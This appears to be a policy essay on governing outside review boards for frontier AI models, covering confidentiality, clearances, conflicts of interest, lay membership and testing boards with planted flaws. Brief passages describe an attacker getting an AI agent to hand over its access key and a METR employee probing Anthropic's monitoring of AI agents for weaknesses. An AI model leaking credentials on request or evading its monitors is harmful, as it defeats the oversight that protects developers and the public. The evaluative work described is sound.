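A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) should define what is confidential, who may see it and how long the duty lasts. It normally exempts information that the reviewer already knew, that is already public, or that a court orders them to reveal. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, so a board's NDA should also let reviewers tell a named regulator about serious dangers.

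Controlled devices can prevent leaks, whereas an NDA mostly helps a company after one has happened. METR's six employees at Anthropic have company hardware and office space, according to Reuters. A company laptop can block copying and record every file its user opens, but the company can also use that record to see which lines of inquiry the reviewers are following. A board could ask the company to let only its security staff see the record, and only when they suspect a leak.

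Companies planning a merger often use a "clean team", a small group that reads both companies' sensitive figures but has no part in either's commercial decisions. The team passes on only conclusions that are safe to share. An evaluator could adapt this by assigning a separate team to each developer, with its own files and no access to what other teams learn about rival developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar within a single audit, where a few team members see the most sensitive material on-site under a stricter NDA.

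However, colleagues outside the clean team can't check its work. Brundage and colleagues also propose using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. That would let more people see the substance, but the board would have to trust the summary, and using a model from the company under review would be unwise.

### METR's six confidentiality levels

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only the people working on a project can see. The levels cover its funding and policy work as well as its access to models. According to METR's February 2026 description of the system, staff put the level at the start of the names of documents and chat channels so that nobody has to remember it. They can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

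The strictest rules apply to unreleased models. METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers. They also work on a secret copy of METR's evaluation code, because changes to the code could reveal something about the model.

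New employees have one-to-one training in which someone asks them awkward questions and they practise not answering. METR warns them about less obvious leaks:

- a meeting title that appears on the display outside a room;
- a denial that METR has access to a particular model, which lets a listener work out the answer by elimination;
- a bet on a public prediction market about something they may know from their work.

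METR logs slips and near misses and discusses what went wrong. Its staff need a physical or built-in security key and an approved device to log in. These controls contributed to its SOC 2 Type I certification, an outside auditor's opinion on the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. A Type I report doesn't cover how well the controls work over time.

The policy also requires staff to base any comments about developers on public information. METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that a company has nothing close to a certain capability, except in official communications. This prevents accidental leaks, but it also means that an employee who knows from confidential work that a company's public claim is misleading may have to keep quiet. A board that adopts these rules should give its members a formal way to raise such a problem.

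### METR's security incidents in 2026

METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in August and explained how it classifies data from AI companies. This is a simpler scheme than the six levels:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Evaluation results on METR's website |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models; keys for using those models |
| Sensitive model access | Answers from private models; hidden chains of thought; keys for models without their normal safeguards |
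| Highly sensitive information | Model architecture, training processes, release dates and internal incidents |

In March, a researcher with no access to the two most sensitive categories was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the app with AI, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its access key, and spent three weeks using METR's account to run public models. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000.

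METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally involve heavy use and it had no bill to check, since the developer had given it the credits for free. The key also had no spending limit. The free credits were therefore a security weakness as well as a conflict of interest.

In May, hackers who appeared to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a flaw that could have exposed unpublished data. The viewer's database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but someone had included some output from private models by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

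METR's internal barriers limited the damage in March, because the stolen key worked only for public models. They were less effective in May, when sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead and added spending alerts where it could. Its security consultant confirmed its findings on the March theft, but public information about both incidents comes mainly from METR itself. A small review board would struggle to match METR's security, so it should leave as much material as possible on the developer's computers.

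### Who can get security clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. People can't apply for one on their own, because a government body or approved contractor has to sponsor them for a job that needs one. Even with a clearance, they may see only what their work requires.

Most AI review doesn't need clearance, since a trade secret isn't classified just because it is valuable. Reviewers need clearance when they have to use classified knowledge of weapons to tell whether a model's answer is correct, or intelligence about who is trying to steal its weights. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

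In the United States, the agency that needs the person usually decides whether to grant a security clearance, after a background investigation into matters such as finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. In late 2024, a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. A board that gets two weeks' notice of a release can't have new reviewers cleared in time, so it needs cleared reviewers in advance.

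Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, though in exceptional cases an agency may give a foreign national with rare expertise limited access to particular material. The restriction matters a great deal in AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37% of leading AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in the United States. A first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality, and some of those who studied elsewhere will have become US citizens, though close ties abroad can still complicate a clearance investigation.

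The British system depends more on how long someone has lived in the country. UK Security Vetting, a government agency, carries out the checks. Applicants normally need about five years' residence for security check (SC) clearance, which covers secret material, and ten for developed vetting (DV), which allows regular access to top-secret material. SC clearance can take weeks and DV clearance months, and the National Audit Office reported serious delays in DV cases in 2021 and 2022. Foreign nationals can get clearance, but the government reserves some posts for British citizens.

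The UK's AI Security Institute has not required high clearance for every job. In its recruitment notices, it has asked for a basic check of identity, right to work and criminal record, and has strongly preferred applicants who could pass a counter-terrorism check. Some posts need more vetting. The institute has also encouraged applicants who don't meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

In 2025 the US Commerce Department told its testing centre to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks and to work with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. That allows specialists without clearance to do much of the testing while other agencies handle classified questions. An AI review board could divide its work the same way. It should have at least two cleared technical reviewers with different employment histories, so that one can step in if the other has a conflict of interest.

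Clearance makes reviewers dependent on the government that grants it. The government can withdraw clearance, which could remove a critical reviewer from a case without anyone formally dismissing her. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must usually submit related writing for government approval, even after they leave. A board shouldn't require clearance for prestige or reassurance when only a few of its questions involve classified material.

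### Company observers and work for rival labs

In October 2026, developers were discussing two further ways to prevent leaks, according to one of Reuters' sources. Company employees would observe embedded evaluators as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

A company observer may make reviewers less effective, though it doesn't reduce the number of reviewers available. Employees are unlikely to criticise their managers in front of the observer, and reviewers may hesitate to follow a suspicion while someone watches. Observers are easier to justify when reviewers handle source code or weights than when they interview employees. Elsewhere, a record of which files reviewers opened would give the company much of the same protection.

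The rule against simultaneous work has more effect when there are few qualified reviewers. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, according to METR. A specialist who did the same at five developers could finish in 15 weeks. If each developer instead required a four-month assignment and barred work for other labs during it, the five reviews would take 20 months.

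A gap between assignments would make this worse. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" among its protocols. For the specialist in this example, six months between assignments would add two years, bringing the total to 44 months. The rule would not delay someone who spends the whole year at one company, but that person would have more time to become friendly with its staff.

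Exclusivity also prevents useful comparisons. A reviewer who has seen two companies' monitoring systems may notice that one lacks a basic safeguard. But companies reasonably fear sharing reviewers with rivals, because a reviewer can't forget one company's training method while reviewing another.

METR later signed agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies evidently didn't ban METR as a whole from working with rivals. A board could accept exclusivity for the few individual reviewers who see training methods or model architecture, and reject it for those who test safeguards or investigate incidents. Any waiting period before reviewers in the first group can work for a rival should last no longer than the secrets they saw are likely to stay valuable.

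### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

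Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

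OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their conduct went beyond working with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private.

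The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI hasn't published what information the researchers mishandled, and METR declined to comment. The researchers can describe what OpenAI told them, but not necessarily everything it found. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while honestly trying to help an investigation.

The dismissals could discourage cooperation whatever the reason for them. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, though this account is second-hand. In a letter quoted in Zvi's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers sensibly asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

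OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo added a rule that Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Zvi. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but asking for confirmation could show managers which employee raised the problem.

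Before a review begins, the developer should give the board written rules that list the subjects employees may discuss and protect anyone who answers in good faith, even if they accidentally say too much. If the developer dismisses an employee who was a reviewer's contact, during the review or in the following year, it should tell the board why in confidence. The board could then check whether the dismissal was related to the review without publishing the employee's personnel file.

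### Checking redactions

The public can't tell whether a blacked-out passage protects a trade secret or the company's reputation, and sometimes readers don't know that anything is missing. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let developers redact any non-public information about themselves, but noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

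A second reader who sees the full text can help, as METR has done for Anthropic's risk reports. For a 2025 pilot report, METR read the unredacted text and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review. For the February 2026 report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

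Because METR depends on developers for access, a board would do better to use a permanent member of its own technical staff as the second reader. Brundage and colleagues already propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. An outside review board could ask for the same full copy and use this procedure:

1. The developer marks every proposed redaction and gives a reason, such as a trade secret, a danger of misuse or a person's privacy.
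2. A second reader who took no part in the assessment compares the full and public versions. If the reason is that a passage is classified, the reader needs the right clearance.
3. For each passage, the reader decides whether the reason is valid and whether the public would reach a different conclusion about the risk if they could see it.
4. Where possible, the reader suggests a safe substitute, such as a range instead of an exact figure.
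5. The board publishes the number of redactions, the reasons for them and the reader's opinion of their effect on the conclusions.

The second reader should also see the evaluator's first draft, because comparing the final texts would not show criticism that the evaluator had already dropped to avoid an objection. The board should set a deadline for resolving disagreements, perhaps ten working days. If the developer still insists on removing a passage, the board can publish the report without it and print the second reader's objection in its place.

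## Lay members

Review boards appoint lay members mainly to help decide whether a risk is worth taking, not to check a developer's tests. That decision is not a technical question, and an AI researcher's answer to it deserves no more weight than anyone else's. Lay members also have to ask for plain explanations, which can expose an assumption that specialists share and no longer notice. A lay member such as a retired teacher has no career in AI to protect but could still own shares in a developer, so the rules on equity should apply to lay members too.

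### Nonscientists and outsiders

IRB rules require a nonscientist and a member from outside the institution as separate requirements, because a person can meet one without meeting the other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the outside member also can't be a close relative of anyone at the institution. An NIH office decided that one person can fill both seats, but Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, thinks the government should reconsider that decision. A full board can't approve a study unless a nonscientist is present, but it can do so without the outside member.

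In practice, both categories are loose. HHS's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* points out that US agencies define a nonscientist differently despite having almost identical rules. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining a hospital's IRB to represent the public after more than 50 years as a research scientist. His doctor, who headed the board, had discussed the role with him. One community member Klitzman interviewed managed the office of a research company whose studies her IRB reviewed.

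An AI board should require its lay members to come from outside the AI field and to have no ties to AI companies. A developer's lawyer may know little about machine learning but still depends on the company for a salary. A retired AI professor may have no tie to any company but is likely to share the field's assumptions.

### How lay members take part in IRBs

Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 American research institutions between 2007 and 2009. Most were chairs or administrators, and only one was recruited as a nonscientific member, so the interviews mainly show how the people who run IRBs see their lay colleagues. Some boards let lay members lead the review of a whole study, while others asked them only to check that ordinary people could understand the consent form. One board gave lay members' opinions extra weight on the form's clarity and would postpone a study if the form was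 unclear.

Most community members received little or no training. One interviewee remembered being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing". A longtime administrator with no scientific training said she sometimes thought her questions were stupid.

Surveys of lay members have had mixed results. Klitzman cites one by Sengupta and Lo of 32 members from 11 IRBs, in which 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists and 78% wanted more education. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that nonscientists at NIH were more positive, saying they contributed actively and felt that others listened. But *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, which surveyed 28 of them and got replies from 89%, found that nearly three-quarters saw the consent form as their main duty.

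People's accounts of their own influence may be wrong. Charles Lidz and colleagues observed IRB meetings directly and reported in 2012 that community members played a smaller part in reviewing studies than other members. A member who speaks less can still be influential, since one good question can change a decision, and some of Klitzman's interviewees described cases where a lay member's contribution was very important. But an AI release has no consent form, so a board that copied the usual IRB practice of having lay members focus on consent forms would leave them with little to do.

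Many IRBs are also unsure whom their lay members represent. One relied on an American Indian adviser who turned out to know little about research in Native communities. A frontier model can affect almost anyone, so a few lay members could not represent everyone. An AI board should instead ask them for their own judgement and consult particular groups when a release would affect those groups most.

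### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Lay people had much more influence in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists disagreed about whether an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's scientists at a council hearing to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations.

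The hearings led to a six-month moratorium and a citizens' board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter how he had chosen the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because it would be hard to find any who knew the subject but had not already formed a view.

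Sullivan appointed nine residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026). *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reported that the chair, who ran the city's health department, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The members began with NIH's safety guidelines and papers from both sides. They could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. Their witnesses included NIH officials, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, the activist group that published Park and Thacher's account. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's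 Law'*. That averages about six hours a week over four months, not counting reading.

The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under NIH's guidelines, with extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to put almost all of them into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and to try to find out whether the organisms survived in workers' bodies. It banned the most hazardous experiments and required each institution's safety committee to include a community representative from outside the institution. The city could fine a violator $200 a day and close the laboratory.

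Formally, the board could only advise the city's health commissioner. But the research was on hold while the board worked, and the council was willing to turn the board's advice into law, so the board had far more influence than the Zurich ethics committee had over the Reddit experiment.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both praised the board's work, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), an opinion article that recommends the board as a model for AI, argues that its clear rules attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge. The rules may have helped, but Harvard and MIT would have drawn many of those companies anyway. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research anywhere since. This supports the decision to allow the research, but it doesn't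 show that the extra safeguards were necessary.

### The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

The UK has given lay people a permanent role in regulating a technical field through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, called the 1990 law that established it the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science democratically accountable.

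The law bars three groups from serving as chair or deputy chair: doctors, people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people directly involved in commissioning or funding research that uses them. The bar covers past work as well as current jobs, so a doctor who retired decades ago still can't chair the authority. People from these groups must make up at least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members. On a 14-member authority, four or five members would come from these groups, and the other nine or ten, including the chair and deputy, would be lay people.

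HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) protect this balance at meetings by allowing the chair to stop a vote from going ahead if most of the members present are professionals. The chair also sets the agenda with the chief executive and appoints committee members, which makes it harder for the professionals to confine lay members to minor tasks.

Lay members still get plenty of technical help. The HFEA's scientific advisory committee can have up to 11 non-voting expert advisers, and at least one of its voting members must have clinical or scientific expertise. A separate committee decides which genetic conditions clinics may test embryos for. It normally meets 12 times a year, with a specialist adviser and a legal adviser present. Its members may not abstain from voting.

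The HFEA is a better model than the Cambridge board for a body that must make many decisions. It has permanent staff and can refuse a licence, whereas the Cambridge board answered one question and disbanded. But the HFEA's rules only give lay members a chance to influence decisions, and don't show how often they overrule the professionals. An AI board could adapt the HFEA's definition by barring anyone who has built frontier models, or directly funded their development, from serving as chair.

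### Whether lay members can catch a technical flaw

A board made up entirely of lay people would depend heavily on whoever briefed it. If a developer tested a model too few times to find a rare fault, or gave it weaker tools than a real attacker would have, a lay member reading a clear summary of the results would probably miss the problem. If the developer also wrote the summary, lay members might approve the model because the briefing sounded competent.

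Park and Thacher reply that political leaders can't check most technical claims either. They choose which experts to believe, and ordinary citizens can do the same by asking what each expert stands to gain. The Cambridge board offers some support for this. Sheldon Krimsky, one of its members, wrote that many assurances of safety rested on analogies and extrapolation from little data. The board also recognised that a hazard might take years to appear, and recommended a national register of people doing the research to allow long-term study of their health.

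The members found these gaps in the argument without having worked in the field. But Krimsky was an academic who helped run a university programme on environmental policy, and he was describing the success of his own board. He may have been better at questioning scientists than most lay members would be.

To weigh experts against each other, lay members also need experts who disagree and are free to speak. Cambridge had well-informed critics in its own universities, and Park and Thacher think these critics were a major reason for the board's critical approach. Critics of an unreleased AI model are rarely free to speak, and even when they are, lay members may side with the better speaker. Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had the more polished argument, though the existing data also favored their position.

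The objection is a good reason to put technical members on the board, but not to leave lay members off. For a major decision, the board could also pay an outside expert to argue against the developer's case, with the same access to the evidence as the developer's other reviewers. Lay members should receive both opinions in writing so that they can compare them directly, which helped people in the research on biased advice.

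### Separating facts from values

Experts should tell the board what is likely to happen and how sure they are, and the whole board should decide whether that is acceptable. For a proposed release, this could work as follows:

1. The board, including its lay members, chooses which harms and benefits to examine.
2. Each technical member estimates how likely the main harms are, gives a range, and explains what evidence would change the estimate.
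3. A lay member restates the findings in ordinary language, and the technical members correct any mistakes.
4. All members discuss whether the benefits justify the risks, then vote with equal weight.
5. The board publishes its factual findings separately from its reasons for accepting or refusing the risk.

When experts disagree about a risk, the board should find out why before it votes, rather than average their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model will contribute to a major cyberattack within a year at 1 in 1,000, and another puts it at 1 in 50. The average is about 1 in 95, which neither expert believes. A board willing to accept a risk of 1 in 200 would approve the model on the first estimate and refuse it on the second.

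Lay members should take part in the first step because facts and values are not always easy to separate. An expert who calls a model "safe" has already decided how much risk is acceptable, and choosing which harms to measure is also partly a value judgement. Cambridge limited its board to questions of public health. The board's members wrote that knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks", but they left wider questions about genetic engineering to others. Park and Thacher regretted that the board had not examined who would benefit from the technology.

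### Numbers, training and pay

A single lay member is easy to ignore and may miss a vote. A nine-member board that decides whether risks are acceptable could have five lay members, including the chair, and four technical members. Recusals will mostly affect the technical members. If two withdrew, five lay members and two experts would remain, so the board should also set a minimum number of technical members for each decision. A board that only checks the quality of tests could manage with three lay members.

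The Cambridge moratorium gave the board time to learn about its subject. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay to research at seven months. An AI review board with two weeks' notice of a release can't hear 75 hours of testimony, so its lay members have to learn most of what they need before the first case. The studies above don't show how much training is enough, but three or four days would be a reasonable start. The board's own staff, not a developer, should teach the members how companies train and test models, and how test results can be misleading.

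Training should also cover probability. At the 1976 hearings, scientists answered questions about "zero risk" with probabilities, which did little to reassure the public. New members could practise on an old case in which the staff know that the developer's evidence had a serious flaw. They should learn which questions would have led an expert to reveal the flaw, though they don't need to find it themselves.

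Pay affects who can serve. Klitzman found that community members were often retired professionals, and 72% of those in Sengupta and Lo's survey had advanced degrees. Some IRBs pay only their community members. An AI board should pay lay and technical members the same daily rate, including for time spent reading. At an illustrative rate of $800 a day, five lay members working 30 days a year would cost $120,000 a year, less than a quarter of METR's top advertised salary. If members served a single fixed term, they would not have to please anyone to be reappointed.

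Cambridge's way of choosing members depended on one official's judgement, and Park and Thacher warned that other cities couldn't count on a similar result. A board could advertise its lay seats and draw names at random from the applicants who meet its conflict-of-interest rules. It should then give the new members a contact on its permanent staff, so they don't have to ask basic questions in front of the experts.

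## Putting a board together and checking that it works

In a hypothetical case, company A wants to know how persuasive its unreleased model is. It plans to pay 2,000 adults to discuss a political question with the model, which will try to change their minds. Half of them will first answer questions about their lives and opinions so that the model can tailor its arguments. Before recruiting anyone, A asks a review board for approval.

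### The expertise the case needs

The board needs four specialties to judge this proposal:

- Model evaluation: can the test measure persuasion, and what might the model do besides argue, such as invent evidence?
- Human experiments: will participants understand what they are agreeing to, and how will the researchers correct any false beliefs afterwards?
- Information security: could 2,000 strangers get anything out of the system beyond a conversation, and who at the company can read the transcripts?
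- Privacy law: may the company collect people's political opinions, which European law specially protects, and may it train later models on them?

For each case, one expert from each specialty normally votes alongside five lay members. They decide whether the knowledge likely to be gained justifies trying to change strangers' political views.

### How many experts to recruit

Suppose, for illustration, that the board has a pool of 12 experts, each with a 40% chance of a conflict of interest in any given case, and that these conflicts are independent. On average, about seven experts will be free to vote. The chance that at least five are free is about 94%. This is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 12, of the number of ways to choose *k* experts from 12, multiplied by 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(12−*k*).

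That looks safe, but the five free experts might include nobody who knows privacy law. With three experts in each specialty, the chance that all three have a conflict is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The chance that every specialty has at least one free expert is therefore:

(1 − 0.4³)⁴ = 0.936⁴ ≈ 77%

| Experts per specialty | Size of pool | Chance that all four specialties are covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 50% |
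| 3 | 12 | 77% |
| 4 | 16 | 90% |
| 5 | 20 | 96% |

Reducing conflicts can help as much as recruiting more experts. If the chance of a conflict fell from 40% to 30%, perhaps because members sold their shares, a pool of 12 experts would cover every specialty 90% of the time. At 40%, the board would need 16 experts for the same coverage.

The formula assumes that conflicts are independent, but experts in the same specialty have often worked for the same company. Suppose all three security experts came from one developer, which submits 40% of the board's cases. All three would have to withdraw from those cases, so the chance of having no security expert would rise from 6.4% to 40%, and the chance of covering all four specialties would fall from 77% to 49%.

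### Matching reviewers to companies

A board can spot this problem by listing its reviewers against the companies whose models it expects to review. In the table below, a tie is any connection that requires recusal under the rules for each role, such as a job that ended less than two years ago. Members have already sold any shares in AI companies.

| Expert | Specialty | A | B | C | D | E | Part in A's case |
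|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model evaluation | Tie | Tie | | | | Witness, no vote |
| 2 | Model evaluation | Tie | | Tie | | | None |
| 3 | Model evaluation | Tie | | | Tie | | Witness, no vote |
| 4 | Human experiments | | Tie | Tie | | | Votes |
| 5 | Human experiments | Tie | | | Tie | | None |
| 6 | Human experiments | | | Tie | | Tie | Reserve |
| 7 | Information security | Tie | | | | Tie | None |
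| 8 | Information security | | Tie | | Tie | | Votes |
| 9 | Information security | | | | Tie | Tie | Reserve |
| 10 | Privacy law | Tie | Tie | | | | None |
| 11 | Privacy law | | | Tie | | Tie | Votes |
| 12 | Privacy law | | | | Tie | Tie | Reserve |

Each expert has ties to two of the five companies, so if all five submit the same number of cases, each expert has a conflict in 40% of them, as in the formula. All three model evaluators have ties to A, so none of them can vote on its proposal. A board that checked only the number of eligible voters would miss this problem, because six experts can still vote.

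The pool covers every specialty for the other four companies. Four out of five is close to the formula's 77%, but if A submitted half the cases, the board would lack a model evaluator half the time. That could easily happen, because the developer that submits the most cases may also have employed the most experts.

The board could have avoided the gap without finding anyone with fewer ties. If expert 3 had a tie to E instead of A, the table would still contain 24 ties, but for every company, each specialty would have an expert with no tie to that company. A board should therefore draw up this table before it finishes recruiting, and prefer candidates whose ties differ from those of its existing members.

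As things stand, three experts and five lay members will vote on A's case. With eight voters, the board needs a rule for ties. Counting a tie as a refusal would be reasonable here, because A can revise and resubmit the proposal.

### When every suitable expert has a conflict

The board should first look outside its own pool for a model evaluator, perhaps on a similar board in another country. If it can't find one in time, it can get the expertise in several other ways without giving a vote to someone with a conflict of interest.

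The simplest option is to take written evidence. Expert 1 left A fourteen months ago after a dispute about testing, while expert 3 earns consulting fees from A. The board asks both the same questions, including what evidence would change their minds, and each answers before reading the other's reply. Expert 2 takes no part because their partner works at A.

Experts 1 and 3 have opposed interests, which makes their evidence more useful. Expert 1 may want to find fault with A, and expert 3 may want to keep a client. If both say the model is likely to invent evidence, the board has good reason to believe them. If they disagree, each can reply to the other in writing, and the voters can see which objections go unanswered. But experts who are opposed on one question may share an interest on another. For example, both might play down a weakness in a testing method they had developed together.

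The board can also pay a second team to repeat the most important work. If A says that the model kept to its instructions in a trial with 500 employees, evaluators with no tie to A could rerun some of those conversations. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that a limited audit of a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. A full repeat could cost more than the persuasion study itself, so the board should have the team reproduce only the results on which approval depends. Brundage and colleagues want several teams "with no shared dependencies" for the highest level of assurance. An evaluator who needs A's permission to test A's next model would not meet that standard.

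The last resort is a necessity waiver, a written decision to let an expert with a conflict vote because nobody else can supply the knowledge in time. Federal advisory committees and NIH panels have their own versions. An AI board's waiver should apply to one case, and someone other than the person who recruited the expert should sign it. The board should publish it with the verdict and include:

- the question that the other voters can't answer;
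- the people the board approached and why they couldn't serve;
- the expert's tie to the company;
- the reasons why written evidence or a second team would not be enough.

The board probably doesn't need a waiver for A's proposal, because two written opinions and a partial repeat should cover the model. A waiver would be easier to justify in an emergency, when the voters had to question a model evaluator and act on the answers the same day. If the board grants two waivers in a year for the same specialty, it should recruit another specialist.

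### Testing the board with planted flaws

A board can have the right mix of members and still miss serious problems. The most direct way to test a board is to give it a proposal with known faults and count how many it catches.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ* by inserting nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

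The error reviewers caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Some reviewers had received face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, but neither kind of training helped much. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier test in which Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in a paper, and no reviewer found more than five.

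Adding a specialist may help more than training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, found little evidence that training or checklists improved reviews. In two trials, adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final paper, though both took place at the same journal.

Several reviewers working separately can also find more flaws than one reviewer can. If each finds 30% of the flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, five of them will together find 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. They will find fewer if they all tend to overlook the same things.

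Investigators have tested ethics boards too. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes how GAO sent three commercial IRBs a proposal to implant a fictitious medical device in women after surgery. One board approved it 7–0. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe", and the only substantial change it requested was a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

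That board had accepted a false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although a search of the agency's public database would have raised doubts. The other two boards refused. One asked for the results of animal tests that the proposal mentioned, and a member of the other called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the researcher's forged medical licence. GAO's test shows that a board can hold a full meeting, vote unanimously and improve the consent form without noticing that it has no evidence of safety. It doesn't show how often IRBs in general would fail, because GAO picked boards with relatively light paperwork.

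Recent tests of AI reviewers offer some ideas for designing these exercises. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, so he made it harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. The best system caught 71 errors, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, he had deleted a statement that the paper reported all its measures, and none of the AI reviews mentioned that some might be unreported.

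Litvak didn't measure how often the systems objected to correct material, which matters because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted flaw. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, checked for this by also giving their systems clean copies of the papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers and graded them as subtle, clear or blatant, to see whether a system missed only the subtle errors or more obvious ones too. Both studies relied heavily on AI models to score the results, and people may make different mistakes.

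An AI review board could test its members with two old case files a year. In one, the staff might change the number of participants in a table, replace the tested model with a slightly different version, and delete the page recording whether its safeguards were on. The other file would have no planted flaws. Members should agree to such tests when they join, without knowing which files are tests. The Linux maintainers who were sent flawed patches had not agreed to receive them, and they had good reason to be angry. Someone outside the board should choose the flaws and mark the answers, because the board's staff would otherwise be judging people they had recruited.

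An AI system could also check a real file before the meeting, if the developer agreed and the system came from a company with no stake in the case. Litvak's best system cost about 30 cents a paper. An AI check would be most useful for finding contradictions and wrong numbers, leaving members more time to ask what the file omits.

### Blind second reviews

Planting flaws in a case tests whether a board can find them. Having a different panel review the same case shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the panel.

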